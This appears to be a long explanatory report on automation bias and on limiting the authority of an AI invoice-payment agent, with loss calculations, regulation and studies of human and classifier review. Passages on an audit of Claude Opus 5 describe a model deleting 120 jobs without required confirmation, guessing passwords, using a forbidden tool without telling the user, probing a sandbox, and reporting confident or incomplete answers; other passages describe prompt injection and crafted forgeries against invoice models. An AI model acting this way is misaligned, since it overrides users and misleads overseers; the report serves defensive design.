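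The effort needed to make a correction may matter more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that the researchers had labelled as AI-generated. People corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Accounts clerks may therefore catch a wrong sum, which they can check on the page, but approve an invoice for consulting work that only a colleague abroad could confirm.

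People are also more likely to accept wrong outputs from an aid with a good record, as the experiment with recruiters suggested. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A company's own test should therefore place the wrong outputs after a long run of correct ones, as in real work.

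Confident wording may make people accept more errors, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed did not test directly. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave its wrong answers confidently, so they could not compare confident wording with hesitant wording. They found that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their own answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. A clerk who says he felt sure of a decision has therefore given only weak evidence that he checked the AI's answer.

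Information about a system's testing can also influence people. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in training. The general public changed their answers almost equally often in both cases.

People may defer to a colleague as much as to a machine. The cadets changed their answers about equally often whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Removing the AI label from the clerks' screen would therefore probably not make them much more careful.

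### Rejecting good advice

A clerk who never changes his mind has an over-reliance rate of 0% and an under-reliance rate of 100%, so neither rate is informative without the other. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts, and that it persists even after people learn that the algorithm is more accurate. Experts who reject wrong advice may therefore do so partly because they resist advice in general.

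People who distrust a good AI system lose some of its benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access may have rejected good advice or not asked the questions that would have produced it. The clerks in the 200-invoice test had a milder form of the same problem. They were right on 88.5% of the invoices with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have been right on 90%.

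The harm can be much greater than a few lost points of accuracy. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Distrust can also help an attacker. If the model flags a forged invoice but a clerk dismisses the warning because the last ten were false, the company pays the forged invoice. A manager who responds to a high over-reliance rate by telling staff to distrust the AI may reduce losses from accepting wrong outputs but increase losses from ignoring correct ones.

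### What business leaders report

Surveys add evidence about real decisions to what experiments show under controlled conditions. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by the market research company GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. In the survey, 29% said they verified AI outputs most of the time, and 31% checked only occasionally. Another 36% cross-checked with a different AI tool.

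The 56% counts leaders rather than decisions, so a leader who made one bad decision among hundreds counts as much as one who made ten. It also includes cases where no reasonable check would have exposed the faulty insight at the time. For both reasons, it is not an over-reliance rate. The figure could be too low, because leaders can report only the errors they discovered and may not want to admit them, or too high, if some blamed an AI for a decision that went badly for other reasons.

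ITPro's article gives neither the number of respondents nor the method. It reports that 26% suffered financial losses, but does not make clear whether this means 26% of all the leaders or only of those who had made such a decision, which would be about 15% of all leaders. GWI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells survey data, and its chief executive used the findings to argue that companies should base decisions on representative evidence from real people. The survey gives a company a reason to examine its own decisions, but it does not provide a number for the loss formula.

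### Signs in the company's own logs

A company can look for over-reliance in the records of its ordinary work if they include, for each case, the AI's recommendation, when the clerk opened and decided the case, which documents he opened, what he decided, and anything the company later learned about the right answer.

The most useful measure compares how often clerks overrule the AI with how often it is wrong. Suppose clerks review 1,000 recommendations and overrule four, and an audit finds that 30 were wrong. Even if all four were among the 30, the clerks caught only about 13% of the errors. The audit must cover a random sample, because complaints and disputed payments reveal only some of the errors.

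The list of documents a clerk opened is more direct evidence. A clerk who approved an invoice without opening the delivery record cannot have compared the two, unless he did it outside the system. Decision times are harder to interpret, since experienced clerks can be both fast and careful. But if they spend 15 seconds on both a one-page bill from an old supplier and a twelve-page bill from a new one, they probably aren't reading the second.

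If clerks overrule the AI less often each month while audits find as many errors as before, they are catching fewer of those errors. The same applies if overrules become rare when the queue is long. Differences between clerks are also worth checking if the company assigns invoices at random. If clerks typically overrule 2% of recommendations, a clerk who overrules at that rate has only about a 0.2% chance of confirming 300 in a row.

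The records can also show under-reliance. Managers may later reverse many of the clerks' decisions to overrule the AI, or clerks may dismiss warnings within seconds and always select the same reason from the menu. The company can look for all of these patterns in other approval records, such as those of programmers who approve a coding agent's actions.

Once clerks know that the company counts opened documents, some will open them without reading them. To get a better measurement, the company can hide the recommendation on a small random share of invoices until the clerk has decided, then record both the clerk's answer and the AI's. This also shows whether the clerks' unaided judgement is getting worse. If clerks review 3,000 invoices a month, a 2% sample gives 60 pairs of answers. But the AI will be right in nearly all of them, so the company still needs seeded errors to find out how many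 wrong recommendations its clerks accept.

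## Deciding what the system may do alone

Once the invented company has estimates of p and c, it can decide how much authority to give its invoice system. It needs to decide this separately for each task, because the same software may file invoices, pay them and edit supplier records, and an error costs a different amount in each.

### Listing and rating the decisions

The company starts by listing every decision the system influences. These include payments and, less obviously, the order of invoices in the clerks' queue, since the last ones of the day may get the least attention. The list goes out of date when a supplier adds functions. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that existing vendors may introduce AI features or agents without any change to the contract.

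Each entry should state what the system may do alone, precisely enough to test. "Handles routine payments" is too vague. A tester can try to break a rule such as "may pay up to €2,000 to an account that has been in the register for at least 30 days".

The company then rates each decision on five points:

- The loss from one wrong decision, which is L in the loss formula.
- Reversibility, meaning how much of that loss the company can recover (r).
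- Volume, which determines how often an error can repeat and how much it would cost to review every case.
- Exposure to outsiders' content. If an attacker can write part of the input, the company has to plan for the p it measured under attack, not for the ordinary error rate.
- Time to discovery, which determines how many attempts (n) an attacker gets before anyone reacts.

Bank examiners in the United States have similar criteria. *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It deals with AI in ordinary banking; "super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general. A law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists consequence, reversibility, autonomy, permissions and data sensitivity among the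 factors. In the framework's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

Adding the five ratings into one score would be a mistake. Changes to bank details, for example, would score lower because they are rare, even though a single wrong change can divert months of payments.

### Four levels of authority

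A system that may only advise gives a recommendation but has no technical means of acting, so a person carries out the decision. A system that may act after approval prepares an action, which other software executes only after a person confirms it. A system that may act within limits needs no approval for cases inside fixed limits on its authority, and every other case goes to a person. A system that may act alone handles every case of its kind, and people check only samples or results afterwards.

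The table applies the ratings to three decisions at the invented company, with illustrative figures.

| | Assigning an invoice to a cost account | Paying an invoice | Changing a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from one error | About €15 of correction work | The invoice amount | Every payment to that supplier until someone notices |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial, if the bank acts quickly | Full for the entry, partial at best for the payments |
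| Volume per month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Outsiders' content | The invoice | The invoice | The request itself |
| Time to discovery | Up to a month | Weeks | Weeks |
| Level | Act alone | Act within limits below €2,000, after approval from €2,000 | Advise |

The system may assign cost accounts alone because the company can correct errors cheaply and a fraudster would gain little from them. Even 500 wrong entries would cost only €7,500. The system may not change bank details alone, because one wrong change costs up to €32,000 if a supplier sends four invoices of €8,000 before it complains about missing payments. Bank details change only 40 times a month, so a clerk can easily handle every change.

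The OCC framework also has four categories, but they rank uses by risk rather than authority. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, covers uses with a possible customer or financial impact and significant autonomy. Because autonomy is one of the criteria, a bank can reduce the risk of a use by giving the same model less authority.

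Some companies may prefer to let an agent act while an employee watches. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action from active monitoring by someone who can intervene in practice. Monitoring can work for a slow process, such as a batch of payments that leaves the bank at 5 p.m., but it can't replace approval for a transfer that takes ten seconds.

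### When review pays

Approval costs labour, so the company needs to know when it is worth the money. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong and R the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, each case costs an average of e × L. With review, it costs R + e × (1 − c) × L, because the company pays for the review and still loses money on the errors that the clerk misses. The second amount is smaller than the first when

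e × c × L > R

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents, so review saves more than it costs if the error rate is above R ÷ (c × L). Suppose L is €8,000 and a clerk who costs €40 an hour spends six minutes on each invoice, which makes R €4. For clerks who catch 90% of the errors, the threshold is 0.06%, or about one wrong recommendation in 1,800. For clerks who catch 14%, it is 0.36%, or one in 280. If the company usually recovers a quarter of its losses, L falls to €6,000 and both thresholds rise by a third.

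The error rate of an ordinary month would be misleading because it leaves out attacks. Suppose the clerks review 3,000 invoices a month, and the model wrongly recommends paying one of them. At that error rate, 0.03%, review looks like a waste of money at either catch rate. But in one month of the year, fraudsters also send 200 forgeries, and 40 of them fool the brittle model. Over the year, the model makes 52 wrong recommendations on 36,200 invoices. That rate, 0.14%, lies between the two thresholds, so review is worth the money only at the higher catch rate.

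| Illustrative costs for one year | No review | Clerks catch 14% | Clerks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | €0 | €144,800 | €144,800 |
| Losses from wrong payments | €416,000 | €357,760 | €41,600 |
| Total | €416,000 | €502,560 | €186,400 |

Weak review costs more than it saves. Better review would save the company €316,160 a year, whereas automating these payments would save €86,560 and leave €416,000 in losses. Even much slower review would be worth paying for, since a review with a 90% catch rate prevents an average loss of €10.34 per invoice, about the cost of 15 minutes of a clerk's time.

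The other remedy is to reduce L. If limits on the payment system cut the loss from each wrong payment to €1,000, the company would lose €52,000 a year without any review, and it could reasonably let the system act alone within those limits. The low catch rate alone does not justify automation, because it does not measure how much the remaining errors cost.

Having a clerk review small invoices is seldom worth the cost. For a €1,900 invoice, even a careful clerk's review is worth its cost only if more than 0.23% of the system's recommendations are wrong. Automatic checks are much cheaper. If comparing the invoice with the order and delivery record costs five cents and catches 60% of the errors, it is worth doing if more than about one recommendation in 23,000 is wrong.

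The formula leaves out two effects. Clerks sometimes reject genuine invoices, and the resulting delays and phone calls belong in R. But when a clerk catches a fake invoice, it also warns the company of an attack, which makes review more valuable than the formula implies.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

Many companies would like to pay for review only where the model is likely to be wrong. A predictive model can usually give a confidence score with each recommendation, so a company might send every invoice that scores below 0.95 to a clerk. Clerks might then review only 10% of the invoices but see 70% of the ordinary errors.

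This depends on the confidence scores matching accuracy, which the company can check on past invoices. Of the recommendations scored about 0.9, roughly nine in ten should have been right.

An attack can break the link between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A fraudster who alters a forgery until the model recommends payment can keep altering it until the confidence is high too. Suppose the model recommends paying 40 forgeries, and 36 of them score above 0.95, the threshold for payment without review. The clerks see only the other four, so even if they catch 90% of what they see, they stop an average of 3.6 of the 40, or 9%. They spend their time on odd but genuine invoices and on the clumsier forgeries.

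An attacker may not need to search for an input that gets high confidence from a language model. If the company asks the model to state its confidence, the model generates the answer as text, and an attacker can hide an instruction in the input telling it to give a high number.

Language models can also give confident but unsupported answers when no one is attacking them. Anthropic ran an automated review of roughly 1.5 million training episodes of Claude Opus 5. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident final answer that the model's reasoning did not support. In one puzzle about folding a cube, the model essentially guessed, but its answer described an analysis of the diagonals that it had never carried out. In an expense-auditing task, an earlier version of the model planned to include two overlapping charges for the same receipt and note the overlap, but it reported the double-counted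 total without the note.

The same model scored near the maximum on a test of whether it reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Its caution on one task is therefore poor evidence of its caution on another, so an accounts department would have to test it on invoices.

Referral is still useful against accidental errors. It may add reviews but should never cancel one that another rule requires. The company can also send clerks a random sample of high-confidence cases, and refer invoices for reasons the model cannot influence, such as a new supplier, a new account number or an amount just below €2,000.

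### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

Telling an agent to ask before it does anything irreversible is not enough, as a simulated scenario from Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5 shows. When a session resumed, the model received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that an earlier approval covered only the action it was given for. In its private reasoning, the model quoted the reminder but then treated the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" as the confirmation. It deleted all 120 jobs in the batch without asking the user.

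The written rule was clear and was in the model's context. The rule failed because the model that was trying to complete the task also decided what the rule meant. If the deletion tool had required a code that only the user's confirmation could generate, the model could not have used the tool without that confirmation, however it interpreted the rule.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. On a separate measure of acting without required human approval, Opus 5 did about as well as the other models or better. Another model judged these scenarios, and the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, not for estimating how often an agent would skip an approval in a company's accounts department.

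Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and some test runs. Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case, the model opened a website with a command-line tool that its written instructions had ruled out, and it did not tell the user. In another, an earlier version tried to reach the web from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. This enforced limit held because the sandbox did not have the flaw that the model tried to exploit.

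Enforced limits can also have gaps. After an accidental logout, an earlier version of Opus 5 guessed common passwords and eventually got into the service by another route that somebody had left open. Similarly, if a company's payment system blocks large transfers but the agent can also reach the bank's website, the agent may still be able to make those transfers there.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

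Value caps are the simplest enforced limits. A cap per payment is not enough to stop a criminal like the fake supplier who sent 50 invoices of €1,900 each. If the payment system also allows no more than €3,000 per bank account per month without approval, it pays the first invoice automatically and sends the second to a clerk, so the criminal gets €1,900 before anyone looks. But he could register ten suppliers with ten accounts, so the company should limit the number of new accounts as well.

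Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that recommends payments needs to read the supplier register but not change it. It should have its own login, because a clerk's login would give it all the clerk's permissions. Morrison Foerster notes that examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the points where an attacker can do damage. The Reuters report *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), published in Khaleej Times, says that US regulators have been asking banks what stops their agents from exceeding their authority.

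Changes of bank details need a fixed rule. The payment system could refuse to pay a new account until a clerk has telephoned the supplier, using a number that was on file before the request arrived, because a criminal would answer the number in a fraudulent request. The rule compares two account numbers, so the wording of the email can't influence it. If each call takes 15 minutes, 40 changes a month cost about €400.

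The company can require two approvers for such changes and for very large payments. The second adds nothing if he signs whatever the first has signed, as the calculation of shared blind spots showed. The software should at least require two different people's logins, neither of which the agent can use. It should also tie each approval to the exact account and amount, so that the approval lapses if the agent later alters either of them. This also prevents an old approval from authorising a new action, as one did with the 120 jobs.

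The company can also separate the component that reads outside content from the one that can act. For example, a model with no tools reads an invoice and can only fill in a few fields, such as supplier number, order number, amount, date and account number. Ordinary software checks the format of each field. A second component, which can request a payment, receives only these fields. A sentence hidden in the invoice about the finance director's approval doesn't reach it, because none of the fields can hold that sentence.

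The separation fails if one of the fields is a free-text comment, because an injected instruction can pass through it. Even without such a field, an attacker may get the reading model to output a false account number, so the company also needs the fixed rule. But the separation limits the attacker to choosing among a few values, whereas an agent that reads the attacker's text directly might follow any instruction its permissions allow.

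### Legal limits

The law may require human involvement in some decisions even if automation would cost less. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber partly for automating decisions that this article restricts.

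In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Clerks who confirm nearly every recommendation may therefore give a company little legal protection under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 protects individuals, so it would not cover most of the invented company's suppliers, though it might cover a refusal to pay a self-employed translator if that seriously affected her.

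The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and in assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its outputs and stopping it. The article also mentions awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

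These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The list does not include paying supplier invoices. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants has more time to prepare for the AI Act, but must already comply with the GDPR.

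The main US guidance for banks on model risk, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover generative or agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC issued it in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for not following it. The guidance would normally cover a statistical model that scores transactions for fraud, but not a language-model agent that releases payments.

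Despite the exclusion, generative and agentic tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The OCC's November framework describes what examiners should look for in these tools but creates no enforceable standards. According to Greenberg Traurig, it also states that a bank generally remains accountable when an outside supplier develops or hosts the system. A bank can therefore expect questions about an agent's limits even though no rule sets them.

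### What the limits cost

Reviewing all 10,000 invoices for six minutes each would take the clerks 1,000 hours a month and cost €40,000. Reviewing only the 3,000 larger ones would take 300 hours and cost €12,000. If some suppliers give a 2% discount for payment within ten days, a backlog that pushes €100,000 of their invoices past the deadline also costs the company €2,000 in lost discounts.

Greenberg Traurig notes that high-volume approvals may also undermine oversight. If the staff who now review 3,000 of the company's invoices had to review all 10,000, they would have 1.8 minutes instead of six for each invoice, including the €8,000 ones.

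The enforced limits take much less labour because they rarely interrupt ordinary work. The cap of €3,000 per account affects only suppliers that send several small invoices in a month. If the cap sends 4% of the 7,000 small invoices to a clerk, the company pays €1,120 a month for 280 extra reviews. Removing the agent's right to edit the register costs almost nothing. Separating reading from acting is more expensive because someone has to build it. It also makes the system less flexible. An agent that never sees the supplier's letter cannot handle an unusual request in it, so a clerk has to.

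As models improve, strict limits may do more harm than good. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 uses tools significantly less recklessly than its predecessors. The model also made no mistakes in a test where confusing evidence suggested intervening but the right decision was to leave a healthy machine running. A company that never revises its limits would lose some of the benefit of such progress. However, these tests do not measure how the agent behaves when an attacker writes part of its input, and the least burdensome limits are worth keeping even for a very good model.

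The company can instead extend the system's authority one step at a time, with evidence for each step. Suppose it wants to raise the limit for unreviewed payments from €2,000 to €3,000, and clerks check a random sample of 1,000 recommendations in that range without finding an error. The true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, careful review would prevent an average loss of €8.10 per €3,000 invoice, about twice its cost of €4. The company would need a clean sample of about 2,000 to conclude that review costs more than it saves in ordinary months. It would also have to repeat the attack tests at the higher limit, because a sample from ordinary months contains few or no attacks.

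## Designing review that catches errors

In the invented company, reviewing the larger invoices paid for itself when clerks caught 90% of the wrong recommendations, but not when they caught 14%. The lower rate is close to what Anthropic measured for people when it compared them with an automated checker as reviewers of a coding agent's commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the results to explain why the company would stop asking most users to approve each command.

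### People and a classifier as reviewers

Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. When it asked for permission to run a command, users agreed 97% of the time. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, even if the tester approved it.

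The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, later stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate did not fall.

Anthropic sells the product, and the study covered one kind of task. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. But a real attacker would try to disguise a dangerous command. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how accounts clerks would perform. The fall during a session is more worrying for a company whose clerks approve invoices all day, although Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 requests.

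The testers were also less likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed. They stopped only six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Using both reviewers would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to just 89.6%.

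### Fewer and weightier approvals

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Many of those rejections probably express a preference rather than correct an error, so the figures don't measure how often users catch errors. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention when a decision matters to them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers 500. The routine referrals in the second system use up attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous action, even though referring more actions seems safer. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments with people, but the fall in the testers' catch rate fits the same pattern.

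*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked AI agents' code for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of line-specific comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period.

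Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure code quality and cannot rule out that the agents improved. The decline in comments fits either explanation, since reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults.

People who get too many approval requests may stop reading them or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review, and in 80 of these the users had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks off. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), so they had not necessarily stopped supervising it.

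The invented company could give its clerks fewer invoices. Suppose ordinary software compares each of the 3,000 larger invoices with the order, the delivery record and the registered bank account, and pays the 2,400 for which everything matches. The clerks' 300 hours a month then allow 30 minutes for each of the other 600, up from six. If 30 of the 40 fraudulent invoices that fool the model are among the 600, and the clerks catch 80% of those, they stop 24, or 60% of all 40. The other ten get paid without review. They might come from a dishonest supplier who bills twice for one delivery, so clerks should also check a random sample of the matching invoices. (These figures are illustrative, as are the others for the company.)

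Coding agents can also ask for one approval of a whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as one way to reduce fatigue. A plan gives the reviewer more context than a single command. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, so the company still needs the enforced limits on payments.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

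A clerk who sees the AI's recommendation to pay before opening the invoice may look for reasons to agree. To prevent this, the software can hide the recommendation until the clerk has recorded a decision. If the two differ, a second person decides.

Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can continue. According to *AI Watchdog*'s (2026) summary of earlier experiments, these designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with little inclination to think hard.

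An accounts department might catch more errors if the clerk had to enter details from the documents, because he can click "pay" without reading anything. For example, he could type the account number from the invoice and the quantity from the delivery record, and the software would compare them with its own data. He couldn't guess the account number, so he would have to look at the invoice. Typing takes time, so the company might require it only for new accounts and the largest payments.

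#### Questions that make people reflect

Another approach is to ask reviewers questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group looked for hidden assumptions in the AI's plan, another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

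Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Combining it with what-if questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company can't choose the best questions by asking staff which they prefer. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people often disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

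For an invoice with a new account number, a question about assumptions might be "How do we know that the supplier asked for this change?" But the experiment concerned writing, and a clerk who answers the same question 50 times a day may start pasting in the same answer. The company would have to test whether the question still raises the catch rate after a few months.

#### Explanations

Having the AI explain its recommendation may help the clerk judge the reasons, but explanations can also make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, according to research cited in *AI Watchdog*. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without help.

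A model's explanation of its decision should make the decision easier to check. If the explanation is that an amount is consistent with previous deliveries, it should link to the delivery record and highlight the quantity, so that the clerk can check it in seconds without having to search for the record. During an attack, the model may be following the attacker's instructions, and a persuasive explanation then makes the clerk less likely to catch the error.

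### Evidence, time and authority

A reviewer can't catch an error that the screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A clerk who sees only the AI's summary has the same problem. The summary may say that someone has confirmed the new bank details when the only confirmation is a sentence in the fraudster's email.

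The clerk needs evidence from a source the attacker does not control. Ordinary software should fetch the account number from the supplier register and the quantity from the warehouse, without passing either through the model. A supplier's letter may still be useful, but the clerk should treat it as the claim to check.

Anthropic applied a similar principle to its classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an injection. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier did worse in a test when it also received this material.

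#### Enough time for each case

The company can measure how long a review takes by timing clerks while they do every step on test invoices. If a full check takes 12 minutes, a clerk with seven hours for reviews can handle 35 invoices a day. To meet a manager's target of 100, the clerk would have to skip most of the checking.

#### Freedom to overrule the system

Reviewers may also see an error and let it pass because objecting is risky. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes such a case at Poland's public employment services, where staff rarely overruled the algorithm. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change they made to its results. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check the corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves.

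A company can create the same fear unintentionally. If a clerk must write a paragraph to refuse an invoice but can pay it with one click, he will refuse only when he is strongly suspicious. Requiring a short reason for both decisions, or for neither, removes this difference. The company should also accept that some refusals will delay genuine payments. If it reprimands a clerk for every late payment but tells him nothing about the forgeries he stops, he will learn to approve invoices.

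#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if they can find errors that the first missed. They should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's verdict and, where possible, use different evidence. For example, one clerk could compare the invoice with the order while another calls the supplier to confirm its bank details. This takes twice the labour, so it suits the 40 monthly changes of bank details better than 3,000 invoices.

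Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody reviews too many submissions from the same agent, and having a second person recheck long runs of approvals. Both ideas require few resources, but the study did not test them.

### Automated checkers and shared errors

Automated checkers don't get tired, but their designers have to balance missed errors against false alarms. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage version of Anthropic's classifier. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length and may allow it.

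Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Suppose a checker for the 3,000 larger invoices performed equally well. With both stages, it would block 83% of the forgeries and about 12 genuine invoices, so someone could call every supplier whose invoice was blocked. The fast filter alone would flag 93% of the forgeries but also 255 genuine invoices, probably too many to check by phone.

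If clerks reviewed those cases at their desks and recognised 60% of the forgeries, they would release the other 40%, and the overall catch rate would be only 56% (93% × 60%). They would have to recognise about 89% to match the two-stage checker. Human review of automated blocks can therefore lower the catch rate, because reviewers can release forgeries that the system had blocked.

#### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

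Checking one AI tool's output with another, as some business leaders do, gives less protection if both tools tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time.

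Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If a company buys the two best models on the market, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A supplier who uses one model to grade another may therefore unintentionally understate the error rate.

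Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

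Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so at least one dissented in about 90% of the cases that the majority got wrong. A company could send cases where the models disagree to a person. However, some of the 15 models will also dissent when the majority is right, and this will happen often, so the company would have to count the false alarms before relying on this method.

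None of these percentages can go directly into the loss formula. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a decision on whether to pay a forgery has only one, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. As with clerks, the right figure for the formula is how often the checker catches forgeries that have already fooled the first model.

A simple rule, such as comparing the account number with the register, may be a better second check than another language model. The rule will also miss some errors, but they are unlikely to be the same ones the first model misses.

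### Replacing routine approval or keeping it

The case for replacing routine approval is that the person approving often isn't checking. Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides instead of the user. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work. A further limitation is that another model graded the harm.

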